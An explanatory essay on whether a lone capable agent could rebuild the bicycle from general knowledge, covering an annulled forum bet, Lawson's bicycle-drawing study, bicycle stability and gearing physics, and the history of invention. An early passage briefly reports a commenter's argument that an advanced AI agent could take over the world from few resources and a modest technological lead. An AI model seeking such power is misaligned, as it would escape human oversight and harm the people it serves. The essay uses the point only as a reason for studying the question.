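# Could a capable agent rebuild advanced technology from general knowledge, and how could the claim be tested?

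## What was claimed, and what happened to the bet about the bicycle?

Reconstruction means making a working version of a technology that already exists elsewhere, without access to instructions or an example. People disagree about how much one capable person could reconstruct from general knowledge, which is what an educated person with no training in the technology knows, including what they have picked up from seeing it in use. Mark Twain wrote a novel about this question in 1889, in which a Connecticut factory man is sent back to King Arthur's court. The disagreement is about what technology mostly consists of. A clever person with time and a workbench could reconstruct a lot if it is mostly ideas that can be worked out again, but would soon get stuck if it depends mostly on trained skills, special tools and other people.

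The argument took a specific form in 2020, under the blog post "Cultural accumulation" by Katja Grace, a researcher best known for her work on forecasting AI. Grace had been wondering whether a person sent back a thousand years or so could gain more social power there than they have at home. Some people she knew had discussed a stronger claim, that certain humans sent back like that would have a shot at taking over the world. She found this implausible, partly because people don't know how familiar machines are built. A person from 2020 who arrives in 1200 has lived among machines that nobody there knows to be possible, but famously doesn't know what a bicycle looks like. She guessed that anything they could rebuild on short notice would be less advanced than a nutcracker, which people in 1200 probably already had.

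The talk of taking over the world also explains why a question about bicycles interested people who think about AI. One commenter used past conquests to judge how easily an advanced AI agent could take over, and held that it could start with few resources and a modest lead in technology. That looks less likely if a lone traveller with modern knowledge could not build even a bicycle.

Grace's "famously" refers to a small tradition of asking people to draw a bicycle from memory. The blog post *Sketches of Bicycles* (2013) is an informal example. Its author had seen a drawing of a bicycle that could not work, and concluded that most people know the parts, such as the seat, frame, chain and pedals, but don't have a good picture of how they connect. The author then asked friends and family to draw one.

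Grace also imagined sending a bicycle expert back in time, someone who regularly builds bicycles at home. She tentatively guessed that this person could introduce the bicycle 600 years early, but that it would not be very ridable, because the expert would lack the machines that make bicycle parts and would not know how those machines work. She was unsure whether the result would be worth paying for. She had picked the bicycle because it is unusually simple. She thought a microwave oven engineer could not introduce microwave ovens in 1200, because too many layers of other technology have to come first.

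Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post also appeared, found the bicycle example uncompelling. He granted that he probably could not draw a bicycle in five minutes, which was about the time limit he had seen in the drawing experiments. But he was "very confident" that he could understand a bicycle and draw it if he had a day or two to experiment and bring together the scattered facts he already knew. He argued that a five-minute sketch predicts little about whether someone could reconstruct a technology with much more time and feedback.

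That reply contains a claim about Habryka and a claim about the experiments, and the second could be true even if the first is false. He might fail at the bicycle, for instance because he needed a week and had given himself a weekend, and still be right that quick sketches are a poor guide. Grace had written "on short notice", so some of the disagreement may have been about how much time people would have. Another commenter wondered about every experiment that reports how many people cannot do some task, and asked how the results would change if the experimenters paid people to take two days or a week off work and work only on the task.

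### The bet

One commenter thought Habryka's confidence was "wild", at least if the rules forbade using the internet, talking to people who know about bicycles, or looking at one. The commenter narrowed the objection in an edit, saying that success was conceivable but less likely than not, and that being "very confident" seemed wrong. The commenter offered to bet at even odds if the two could find a good operationalisation, meaning a procedure with an observable outcome to replace the vague word "understand".

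Habryka said he would probably give up a weekend for $500, perhaps with a friend for company. He had in mind an acquaintance who had livestreamed an attempt to work out a piece of physics (relativity, he thought) from first principles, reasoning from basic facts and his own experiments without recalling or looking up the answer. Habryka promised not to look up how bicycles work, to avoid pictures of them for a week while the two decided whether to go ahead, and to stay out of the other comments in case they explained bicycles. His opponent agreed to the $500 and asked him to say so if he or the friend was secretly an expert who had been fixing bicycles for years. Habryka had only changed the chain on some bicycles and adjusted the brakes, each a few times.

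Still, someone who has changed a bicycle chain has handled the drive, and a ban on pictures does not remove that memory. The weekend could have tested general knowledge plus two days of thought. That is a fair model of the time traveller, who has also seen bicycles, but it is far from first principles in the strict sense.

The even odds limited what the bet could show. Someone who gives Habryka a probability *p* of success expects to gain 1000*p* − 500 dollars by backing him, or 500 − 1000*p* dollars by betting against him. Both sides therefore expect to gain whenever one puts *p* above one half and the other puts it below, however close their estimates are. If, for illustration, "very confident" meant 90% and "less likely than not" meant 40%, success would be 2.25 times as likely on Habryka's view as on his opponent's, and failure would be six times as likely on the opponent's view as on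 his. On those numbers, a failed weekend would have been strong evidence against Habryka's confidence, but a good drawing would have been only weak evidence against his opponent's doubt.

Both bettors worried about how to grade the drawing. The opponent suggested having a bicycle expert list the important aspects of a bicycle beforehand. The drawing would pass if it included nearly all of them, perhaps 90%. The expert would also look at the drawing afterwards, maybe with a written explanation from Habryka, and judge whether the bicycle would work or had a clear mistake that would make it fail. Habryka couldn't help write the list, so the opponent felt bound to stay out of it too. The opponent saw at once that much of the bet would then depend on what a stranger took "understanding" to mean.

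Habryka was not sure how to grade it either. He wanted to be forgiving about anything a builder would obviously work out during assembly, and pretty unforgiving about things that are hard to work out even then. This comes close to a distinction between visible faults, which are obvious during assembly, such as a frame that stops the front wheel from steering, and hidden faults, which appear only in use or under measurement, such as a bearing that wears out in a week. The opponent thought this seemed right and suggested that they might just look at the result and discuss it. A further comment gave the standard as whether someone who built from the drawing would end up with a working and decent bicycle, even if it lacked modern refinements, and that met with agreement too. But no one in the thread named an expert, gave a list or settled on a pass mark.

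Habryka got started anyway. He and a friend recorded themselves on video as they worked, and they soon had a set of drawings he felt pretty confident in. He wanted to run more experiments, but there were bicycles in his backyard, so he did not want to leave the house. He asked whether he could design the bicycle in 3D modelling software instead of testing a prototype. His opponent agreed and became more optimistic about Habryka's chances, but still put them below 50%, so the bet stood.

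It is unclear how much the software could have settled. An ordinary modelling program shows whether parts collide and whether the wheels can turn, so it catches many visible faults. It will not show a rim buckling under a rider unless the user supplies the loads and material properties, which a person working from general knowledge would have to guess.

A reader who had brought up the bet at a party later asked who had won. Neither side had. Habryka had recorded some videos, but it was hard to tell whether they were detailed enough to demonstrate competence, so the two annulled the bet. They reached no verdict on the drawings, so the episode is not evidence for or against the claim that a person can work out a bicycle in a weekend.

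A much smaller bet was easier to judge, because anyone can check a bicycle for screws and see whether it carries a rider. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How to Make a Sweet Ride From Only Wood and Glue*, a casual £1 bet in England led to a project to design and build a bicycle from only wood and glue, without bolts or screws. The maker, Thompson, has built three. The newest has 88 wooden parts and weighs about 85 pounds, and a fit cyclist can ride it at about 35 miles per hour. The project doesn't show whether an agent could rebuild technology from general knowledge, because Thompson was a cycling enthusiast who could study real bicycles. It does show how long the work can take even for someone who already knows what he is making. Thompson spent 120 hours on preparation, 40 on cutting and 400 on assembly, which is seventy eight-hour days, though the rule against metal must account for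 many of them.

### Five things the claim could mean

Some of the trouble was there from the start, because the people in the thread did not all mean the same thing by "could rebuild a bicycle." The phrase covers at least five achievements of rising difficulty.

| Level | What success would mean for a bicycle | Who had it in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A correct drawing | The main parts are there and connect in the right way | Grace, when she wrote that people do not know what a bicycle looks like; Habryka, with "understand and draw"; the opponent, with the checklist |
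| 2. A design that would work | A builder who followed it would get a machine that functions | The opponent, with the expert's second look at the drawing; Habryka, with his rule about which faults to forgive |
| 3. A build from shop materials | A reasonable bicycle within about a month, from hardware-store stock | The opponent, as the result that would be most surprising |
| 4. A build with the tools of an earlier age | A machine in wood, cast iron and leather, with help from local craftsmen | Grace, with her bicycle expert in 1200 |
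| 5. A product worth using | A machine from that same workshop that people would pay for and ride | Grace, who was unsure that even the expert could do it |

Habryka promised a feat at level one of this scale, or level two if "understand" is read strictly, but his conclusion was about reconstructing a technology, which begins at level three. His opponent noticed the gap. A real build in a month would have been the most surprising result, and the opponent pointed out that a hardware store is probably a better starting point than the year 1200. Habryka agreed that a real build was the most interesting version, but he did not want to spend a month on it. The $500 bet therefore covered only the levels that were easy to test, and a clear win would have done little to resolve Grace's doubts about 1200.

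A loss might not have settled much either. Someone building a bicycle discovers mistakes while working with the materials, which doesn't happen when drawing one, so a person could produce a bad drawing after a weekend and still build a decent bicycle after a month in a workshop. The levels rise in difficulty for a given amount of time and feedback, but in this dispute the time varied enormously. The drawing experiments allowed five minutes, Habryka wanted a day or two, and his opponent thought about a month. Another commenter allowed a lifetime, and thought that a person who knew in detail how a bicycle works, and was willing to start with something like a blacksmith's apprenticeship, could invent it 600 years early, or perhaps 550 after devoting a life to it.

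People also meant different machines by "bicycle". One commenter asked what a bicycle is and posted pictures of three candidates: a running machine from about 1820, which the rider pushes along with the feet; a Michaux machine with pedals on the front wheel; and the Rover safety bicycle of the 1880s, which has a chain to the rear wheel and looks much like a modern bicycle. A carpenter in 1200 who had once seen the running machine might well manage to copy it, but the Rover needs a chain and good bearings. Claiming to be able to rebuild "a bicycle" is therefore a much stronger claim if it means the Rover than if it means the running machine.

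A recent build shows how far apart levels four and five can be. Hackaday's *A Bicycle Built on an Italian Renaissance Tech Base* (2026) describes how the YouTube channel How To Make Everything built a bicycle as Leonardo da Vinci might have invented it. The machine resembles the wooden running machines of the early nineteenth century, but it has pedals and a brake, both based on drawings in Leonardo's notebooks. The brake is a steel band around a drum, which the rider tightens with a lever, and Hackaday thinks it probably works as well as anything could on iron rims. The channel made the chain by hand from another of Leonardo's sketches, but it cannot get the bicycle up to riding speed.

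That is level four, or nearly (one reader complained that the balls in the bearings were modern), but clearly not level five. It is also a single attempt by people who knew exactly what a bicycle is, so it cannot show what general knowledge would achieve. It doesn't show the limit of Renaissance craft either. Readers of the article attributed the trouble to rough, uneven parts that make the chain catch and wobble, and thought a careful worker of the period would have done better, for example by turning the pins on a lathe.

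One of those readers also suggested putting paper between the links before hammering the ends of the rivets flat, then dipping the chain in water or oil. The paper turns to mush and drops out, leaving a gap that lets the links turn. A person could think about bicycles for a whole weekend without discovering this trick, but anyone can use it once it is written down. It is harder to pass on how hard to strike the rivet and how a link feels when it is loose enough. This is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and usually learn by practice or from another person. Habryka's drawings would not have required any tacit knowledge, however good they were.

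## What do people know about a bicycle, and what would they still have to work out?

Long before the bet, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson used the bicycle sketch in an experiment, reported in *The science of cycology* (2006). She gave people an outline of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw in the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then looked at sets of four pictures and circled the one that showed each part in its usual position. The pictures were a check on the drawings, since someone who knows where a chain goes may still draw it badly. The test took five to ten minutes.

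Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the machine. In a frame error, a bar joins the front wheel to the back wheel, so the rider cannot steer. In a pedal error, the pedals sit somewhere other than between the wheels and inside the loop of the chain. In a chain error, the chain does not run around the pedals and the back wheel. Most people who made a chain error looped the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

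The first two groups were students, prospective students and their parents, and most of them rarely or never cycled. Lawson gave the second group what she called a "heavy and rather patronizing hint", telling them that wobbly lines didn't matter and asking them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers. The third group, her experts, came mostly from a cycling campaign and cycling and caving clubs, and 88% of them cycled at least once a week. A fourth group of non-experts could look at a real bicycle while they worked.

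| Group | Frame errors | Pedal errors | Chain errors | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 12% (26%) | 7% (4%) | 36% (28%) | 44% (40%) |
| 94 non-experts with the hint | 23% (46%) | 11% (5%) | 50% (43%) | 60% (55%) |
| 68 cycling experts | 3% (7%) | 4% (1%) | 6% (9%) | 9% (13%) |
| 58 non-experts looking at a bicycle | 2% (7%) | 3% (0%) | 12% (5%) | 16% (12%) |

The first figure in each cell is for the drawings and the bracketed one is for the multiple-choice questions. The breakdown by part in the last row comes from Lawson's informal write-up, also called *The Science of Cycology*. Lawson explains there that people did worse on the frame when they had pictures to choose from because many were so unsure of it that they left it out of their drawing, which Lawson did not count as an error.

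The hint did not help. The second group did worse than the first, and Lawson thinks this was mostly because it had a larger share of women, who made far more errors than men. In the first group, 65% of women and 22% of men made at least one drawing error. In the second, 75% of women and 25% of men did, so neither sex improved. Lawson could not explain the difference between men and women. Non-expert men did about as well as expert women, even though the women cycled much more, and she found no clear sex difference in similar tests with rowing boats and cranes.

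The study's best evidence for Grace's side is that the hint failed. People who had spent a few minutes thinking about what a chain does still put it in the wrong place. But more than half of the first group made no drawing errors, and nine in ten regular cyclists made none. "People don't know what a bicycle looks like" is therefore true of roughly half of non-cyclists. Habryka, who had changed chains and adjusted brakes, would probably have passed Lawson's test in five minutes, but that would have been weak support for his side because the test sheet already showed the rest of the bicycle.

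### Confidence and correction

Lawson was following up work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who in 2002 described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

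People rated their understanding higher before they wrote their explanations than afterwards. They overestimated more for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capitals, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain the result. Rozenblit and Keil suspected that visible parts make the illusion worse, because people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. Something similar happened in Lawson's fourth group, where some people who had a bicycle in front of them to copy came away thinking they knew more about bicycles than they had realised.

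Another possible cause is the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to hear which button to press, not about radio waves. A cyclist who rates their understanding of bicycles highly may likewise be thinking of how to ride one.

All this is a reason to discount Habryka's confidence, though not to ignore it. Across Lawson's first three groups, people who rated themselves higher beforehand did make fewer errors, but the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.43 in size, so the ratings account for only about 12% to 18% of the variation in errors. The size of the drop in ratings also can't be a direct measure of what people don't know about a particular device, because in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people lowered their ratings of one thing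 after trying to explain something unrelated.

Lawson's non-experts hardly lowered their ratings, from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second. This is understandable, because someone who draws the chain around both wheels doesn't see it jam and so gets no sign that anything is wrong.

Lawson uses her own diving accident to show that people often make no use of what they know until something physical forces them to. She had offered to fetch weight belts for two friends from a boat a few metres away. She had carried lead belts for years and knew that her own was set to leave her only just buoyant, but she put it on, took a spare belt in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She dropped the spare belts, reached the ladder, and afterwards easily understood her mistake.

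The five-minute tests measure only quick recall. Habryka's objection to them matters a lot for the errors Lawson counted, because nearly all of those are visible faults. A builder who runs a chain around both wheels will notice the mistake the first time they turn the handlebars. One of the pedal errors she counted, attaching the pedals to the centre of the front wheel, produces a working machine, the Michaux velocipede, which people bought and rode in the 1860s. The tests therefore underrate someone like Habryka where mistakes are easy to fix. They also greatly overrate what people know, because they include no questions about spokes, bearings or the angle of the fork.

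### The bicycle part by part

Most parts of a bicycle can go wrong in both ways. Some hidden faults appear on the first ride, others after a month or only in the rain, and the builder has to wait for them to appear before trying again. Lawson tested only the frame, pedals and chain, so any claim about what casual users remember of the other parts is a guess.

| Part | What a casual user probably remembers | What they must find out | Visible fault | Hidden fault |
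|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Bars between the seat, pedals and wheels | The front wheel needs its own fork; how strong the tubes and joints must be | The front wheel cannot turn | A joint cracks after months of riding |
| Steering | Handlebars turn the front wheel | How far to tilt the steering axis and how far forward to set the wheel | The wheel hits the frame | The bicycle wobbles or is hard to balance |
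| Drive | Pedals and a chain | Which wheel to drive, the gear ratio, how even the links must be | The chain joins both wheels | The chain jumps under load, or the gear is exhausting |
| Wheels | A rim and thin spokes | The spokes have to be tight | The rim rubs on the frame | The rim folds in a corner |
| Bearings | Little or nothing | What to put between axle and hub, how hard and how tight | The wheel will not spin | Friction and looseness grow over weeks |
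| Brakes | A lever and something that rubs | Leverage, pad material, how hard to brake the front wheel | The pad misses the rim | The brake fails in the wet, or throws the rider |
| Tyres | Rubber with air inside | An airtight layer, a valve, a way to hold the tyre on | It will not hold air | It leaks slowly or rolls off the rim |

People can picture the spokes of a bicycle wheel clearly and still misunderstand how they support the hub. The lower spokes are far too thin to hold it up as legs hold up a table, though it is natural to imagine that they do. A slender rod that can pivot at its ends buckles under a load of π²*EI*/*L*², where *E* is the stiffness of the material, *I* depends on the thickness of the rod and *L* is its length. For a steel spoke 2 millimetres thick and 30 centimetres long, this is about 17 newtons, the weight of less than two kilograms.

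The wheel works because the builder tightens the spokes until they all pull on the rim. The rider's weight then slightly reduces the tension in the lower spokes instead of compressing them. A wheel with loose spokes can look right and spin freely but still collapse in the first hard corner.

Someone who didn't know this could use a wooden cartwheel instead, and other parts have similar substitutes. Karl von Drais made the first bicycle, his running machine of 1817, from wood with iron tyres. Hans-Erhard Lessing's *What Led to the Invention of the Early Bicycle?* (2000) reports that in an earlier four-wheeled vehicle Drais ran a polished axle in plain brass bushings, without ball bearings. Each substitute lets a builder skip something they don't know, but adds some weight or friction. A modern rider who had to guess at everything would probably end up with a heavy machine that more or less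 worked, though making a good bearing is a separate problem.

Mistakes with brakes are more dangerous. When a rider brakes with the front wheel, the back wheel lifts once the deceleration exceeds *g* × *b*/*h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *b* is how far the combined centre of mass of rider and machine lies behind the point where the front wheel touches the road, and *h* is the height of that centre of mass above the road. If *b* is 65 centimetres and *h* is 110, plausible figures for a modern bicycle, the limit is about 0.6 *g*. For a rider sitting almost above the front wheel, with *b* at 30 centimetres and *h* at 150, it is only 0.2 *g*. A builder who tested the brake on a stand would learn how hard it grips, but might not discover this lower limit until a rider went over the handlebars.

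### Why a bicycle stays up

The steering has the strangest hidden faults, because even experts misunderstood it for most of a century. A moving bicycle balances by steering towards the side it is falling to, which brings the wheels back under the rider. Normally the rider does this with the handlebars, but many bicycles can do it with nobody on them, and will recover from a sideways push if they are rolling fast enough. Engineers call this self-stability.

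Two explanations became standard. In the gyroscopic one, leaning a spinning front wheel to the right produces a twist that turns it to the right. The other relies on trail, which is how far the front wheel's point of contact lies behind the point where the steering axis would meet the ground. Trail makes the wheel follow like a caster on a shopping trolley, and when the bicycle leans, the upward push of the ground also tends to turn the wheel.

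The German researchers Felix Klein and Arnold Sommerfeld argued in the early twentieth century that the gyroscopic effect was necessary. The British chemist David Jones cast doubt on this in 1970, when he tried to build a bicycle that nobody could ride. He added a disc that spun backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect, but he could still ride the bicycle with no hands, though barely. He then moved the front wheel four inches forward, which made the trail negative. That bicycle fell over when he let it go at speed, according to Scientific American's *A Bicycle Built for None*, and his experiments persuaded many people that trail was the key.

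Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011) showed in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* that a bicycle needs neither effect to balance itself. They started from an 1890s model that describes a bicycle by 25 measurements of shape and mass. For small movements, the model reduces to two linked equations, written together as *Mq*″ + *Cq*′ + *Kq* = 0, where *q* stands for the lean and steering angles and the dashes mark rates of change. *M*, *C* and *K* depend on the bicycle's shape and mass, and *C* and *K* also depend on its speed.

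The solutions are built from terms of the form *e*^(λ*t*), with four values of λ. If all four have negative real parts, every wobble dies away and the bicycle is self-stable at that speed. If any has a positive real part, some wobble grows until the bicycle falls.

The team set the gyroscopic terms and the trail to zero, reduced the rest to eight measurements, and found designs that were still stable. They then built one with small wheels, a second set of wheels spinning backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect of the first, and a trail of minus 4 millimetres. They calculated that it would be self-stable above 2.3 metres per second, about 8 km/h. It coasted upright until it slowed to about 2 metres per second, and it recovered when they hit it sideways at higher speeds.

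The bicycle steers into a fall because of where its weight sits. The front part's mass is ahead of the steering axis and lower than the rear frame's. A low mass topples faster than a high one, as a pencil standing on end falls faster than a broomstick. The front therefore tends to fall faster than the back, and because a hinge joins them, this turns the front wheel towards the fall.

The two classic effects are not sufficient either. Kooijman and colleagues found designs with both a gyroscopic front wheel and positive trail that are unstable at every speed. They found no simple recipe for stability, and reported that almost any self-stable bicycle becomes unstable if just one of three things is misadjusted: the trail, the spin of the front wheel or the position of the front part's weight. Arend Schwab, one of the team, told Scientific American that before the work he too would have credited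 the gyroscopic effect and trail.

This need not stop someone from rebuilding a bicycle from memory, because a rider can balance a bicycle that is not self-stable, although bicycles that are hard to ride tend to lack self-stability. People had been riding two-wheelers for some eighty years before the first mathematical treatments appeared in 1897 and 1899, and builders had managed by trial and error.

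The bicycle clearly came before the theory behind it, but technology does not always come before theory. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) describes two large American studies of where innovations come from. One traced most of them to engineering and practical projects, and the other to basic research. Critics thought both studies lacked rigour.

A builder working from memory could still get the steering wrong. The trail is (*R* sin *a* − *d*)/cos *a*, where *R* is the radius of the wheel, *a* is the tilt of the steering axis from vertical and *d* is how far the fork sets the wheel's centre forward of that axis. For a wheel with typical values, a radius of 33.4 centimetres, a tilt of 17 degrees and a forward setting of 4.5 centimetres, the trail is 5.5 centimetres, within the 2 to 10 centimetres that Kooijman and colleagues give for modern bicycles.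 A builder who remembers that forks curve forward but forgets that the steering tube slants gets a trail of minus 4.5 centimetres, the same kind of mistake that Jones made on purpose. The drawing would look fine to most people, but the first ride would expose the problem. Bending the fork back would be an easy repair, so this fault is less serious than many hidden faults.

### Gearing

Most people remember that a bicycle has a chain connecting the pedals to the wheel. Fewer could explain its main advantage, which is that it lets the wheel turn faster than the pedals.

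Suppose the toothed wheel at the pedals has 44 teeth and the one at the back wheel has 16. One turn of the pedals pulls 44 links of chain, which turn the back wheel 44/16 = 2.75 times. If the back wheel is 2.1 metres around, the bicycle moves 2.75 × 2.1 ≈ 5.8 metres per turn of the pedals. At 70 turns a minute, that is about 404 metres a minute, or 24 km/h.

When the pedals are fixed to the front wheel, each turn of the pedals turns the wheel once. A wheel 1 metre in diameter covers 3.1 metres per turn, so pedalling at the same rate produces only 13 km/h. The rider can pedal faster, but not nearly twice as fast for long. A bigger wheel also increases the speed, which is why the penny-farthings of the 1870s had such large front wheels. The largest were about 1.5 metres across, which gives 4.7 metres per turn and about 20 km/h at the same pedalling rate.

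To match the chain-driven bicycle, the front wheel would need a diameter of 5.8/π, or about 1.84 metres. The rider's legs would be too short for this, because they must reach from a saddle above the wheel to a pedal below its centre, a distance of at least the wheel's radius plus the length of the crank. With a 14-centimetre crank, the distance is 89 centimetres for the 1.5-metre wheel, which many adults would already struggle to reach, and 106 centimetres for the larger one. Lessing makes a similar calculation for a four-wheeler that Drais built in 1816 with cranks on its back axle, and concludes that it would have needed wheels 2.1 metres across to give a gear that riders today find comfortable.

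A higher gear gives less forward push for the same force on the pedals. Ignoring friction, the work the rider does in one turn of the pedals equals the work done in pushing the bicycle forward. If the pedals travel around a circle 1.07 metres long and the rider pushes with an average force of 200 newtons, the bicycle gets 37 newtons of forward push in the chain-driven gear and 68 newtons with the 1-metre front wheel. The front-wheel machine is slower but better on a steep hill. Somebody who remembered only what a bicycle looks like would still have to work out a reasonable compromise between speed and push. A poor choice would be a hidden fault but a mild one, because the bicycle would still work and the rider's knees would soon hurt.

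### Which steps took longest

Inventors took centuries to arrive at the bicycle, whose design casual users only partly remember. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, traces human-powered vehicles back to the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana. In the early 1400s Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage whose driver would pull a loop of rope connected to the wheels by gears. Inventors kept trying to build human-powered carriages for the next four centuries.

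Drais, a civil servant in Baden on paid leave, started the same way. His first vehicle, in 1813, had four wheels and a treadmill on the back axle, and his second replaced the treadmill with cranks. In 1817 he put two wheels in line and pushed himself along with his feet. His first reported ride, from Mannheim on 12 June, averaged about 8 miles per hour by Lessing's account. The machine became a fad in Europe in 1818 and 1819 but then lost popularity, partly because riders annoyed other people by using it on pavements and in parks.

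Pedals came next. Pierre Lallement patented them in the United States in 1866, and Pierre Michaux made the design popular in France from 1868, although rival claims go back to 1839. The Rover, with its chain to the back wheel, followed in 1885, and John Dunlop's air-filled tyre in 1888.

By these dates, it took about 400 years to get from the first carriage design to two wheels in line, 49 years to add pedals, 19 to move from pedals on the wheel to a successful chain drive, and 3 to reach the air-filled tyre. A child today could suggest the two steps that took longest, putting the wheels in line and adding pedals. This seems to strongly support Habryka's view, but only if inventors were held up because they lacked the ideas. If bad roads or poor steel held them up, knowing the answer would not have helped them.

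Lessing attributes Drais's 1817 invention to a shortage of horses. In his account, harvests failed from 1812, armies marched through Baden, and the 1815 eruption of Tambora brought a year without a summer. Horses starved or were slaughtered, and Drais looked for a replacement. Jost Pietsch, in *An Investigation of Tambora Hypotheses I & III* (2017), found little to support this. He could not find the sentence about slaughtered horses that Lessing had quoted from a newspaper notice, and the "disrupted transport" in the same notice was a misreading of *Verkehr*, which then meant trade. Baden's harvest fell by only 16% in 1816. The number of horses in Germany fell by 13% between 1800 and 1816, a decline Pietsch attributes to the Napoleonic wars.

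Pietsch thinks the idea came from ice skating, and Drais himself said so. Lessing also thinks skating played a part. Pietsch's case against the volcano explanation seems strong, but the skating explanation doesn't show why nobody invented the bicycle earlier, since people had skated for centuries.

Crawford doubts that poor roads were decisive in delaying the bicycle, because people can ride on dirt, and because roads improved after bicycles became common, partly at the urging of cyclists. He also doubts that horses delayed it, since a bicycle was cheaper to buy and much cheaper to keep. He finds materials a more convincing explanation, but only for the later stages. A commercially successful bicycle probably needed good metalworking and air-filled tyres, but an experimental one could have had a wooden frame, metal-rimmed wheels, and a belt or treadles instead of a chain.

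The missing pedals are the best evidence that materials did not hold up the early steps. A year before the running machine, Drais had built an axle with cranks that a person turned with their feet, but he never combined the two. Pietsch suggests that this was because he thought of the running machine as a way to skate over land. That is speculation, but a lack of steel can hardly be the reason.

IEEE Spectrum's *Slow Cycling* (2017) notes that the modern bicycle arrived more than a century after James Watt's improved steam engine and half a century after far more complicated locomotives. The article attributes the delay to both a failure of imagination and a run of obstructive circumstances. The delay is less surprising given how little power a rider has. A locomotive can haul tonnes of its own iron, but an ordinary rider can sustain only about 100 watts, so a bicycle has to be light and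 run smoothly. The article also calls Drais's machine too heavy and clumsy, whereas Lessing puts it at under 50 pounds, about as much as a Dutch city bicycle today. Weight was probably a bigger problem once builders wanted metal frames and chains.

Crawford favours broad economic and cultural causes. Societies needed enough surplus to support tinkerers such as Drais, and people had to get into the habit of trying to improve things. He compares the bicycle with the flying shuttle of 1733, which sped up weaving and needed little more than wood and string, yet nobody had thought of it for thousands of years. This explanation may well be right, but it is hard to test because it would explain why almost any invention came late. It fits the early steps better than the later ones, since many workshops could have made two wheels and a crank long before 1817 but could not have made light chains, wire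 wheels or rubber tyres.

Sociologists have added that inventors had to find out what riders wanted. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) summarises Pinch and Bijker's account, in which the modern design settled over nineteen years as women, elderly men and racing cyclists each came to see their own problems with the bicycle as solved. The high wheel suited athletic young men who didn't mind falling off, and low wheels and air-filled tyres later made the bicycle safe enough for others.

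Dunlop meant the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, which racers did not care about, and few people liked the look of it. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, describes how racers changed their minds when the tyre turned out to be faster. A person rebuilding a bicycle today could skip that dispute because they already know that the tyres should have air in them, but they would still need to make a tube that holds it.

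## How far can trial and error go, and how much does knowing the goal help?

Anyone rebuilding a bicycle from memory has to find out by experiment whatever they don't remember. How long this takes depends heavily on whether they can check their guesses one at a time.

Suppose a machine involves eight design choices with four options each, and only one combination works. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, so a builder who tried one a day could need about 180 years. If the builder can test each choice separately, four trials per choice are enough. That makes at most 32 trials, or about a month. Remembering five of the eight choices changes the figures like this:

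| What the builder can test | Trials if all eight choices are unknown | Trials if the builder remembers five |
|---|---|---|
| Only the whole machine | 65,536 | 64 |
| Each choice separately | 32 | 12 |

Memory cuts the work by a factor of 1,024 in the top row and by less than three in the bottom row, so it helps most when experiments are least informative. Someone who remembers none of the choices but can test each one separately also finishes sooner than someone who remembers five but can test only the whole machine. This supports Habryka's point that a day or two of experiments is very different from five minutes with a pencil.

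The low figures apply only when feedback is clear and the parts are independent. In a combination lock with eight four-position dials, the right position for one dial doesn't depend on the others. But a good lock stays shut until all eight are right, so a thief may need all 65,536 trials. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks in the right position, 32 trials are enough. Visible faults are like the clicks because they show which part is wrong. A bicycle that is merely tiring to ride is closer to the good lock, since the cause could be the bearings, the tyres or the gearing.

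Trial and error can also fail when parts affect each other and the builder changes only one at a time. Suppose a builder starts with a penny-farthing whose front wheel is 1.5 metres across. Adding a chain drive with a ratio of 2.75 makes the bicycle travel 13 metres per turn of the pedals, which makes them far too hard to push. Fitting a 67-centimetre wheel without the chain drive gives only 2.1 metres per turn, or about 9 km/h at 70 turns a minute. The builder rejects both changes because each makes the bicycle worse on its own, although together they give the comfortable 5.8 metres per turn of a modern bicycle.

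A builder who knows which two of the eight choices interact can try all 16 combinations of those two and test the other six choices separately, for at most 40 trials. A builder who knows only that some pair interacts may have to try every way of changing two choices in the current design at once. There are 28 pairs and nine ways to change both choices in each, so this takes 252 further trials. Much of the practical value of understanding a machine may come from knowing which choices to test together.

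The calculation also assumes that the builder's list includes the right options. Someone who has never thought of tightening a wheel's spokes won't discover the idea by testing thicker and thinner spokes.

### Keeping what already works

Builders also save time if a failure doesn't undo their earlier successes. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so a phone call undoes only his work on the current assembly.

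Simon supposed that a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then gets through a whole watch undisturbed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts, and he loses about 100 parts' worth of work with each interruption. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes nine out of ten of them undisturbed and loses about five parts' worth of work when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

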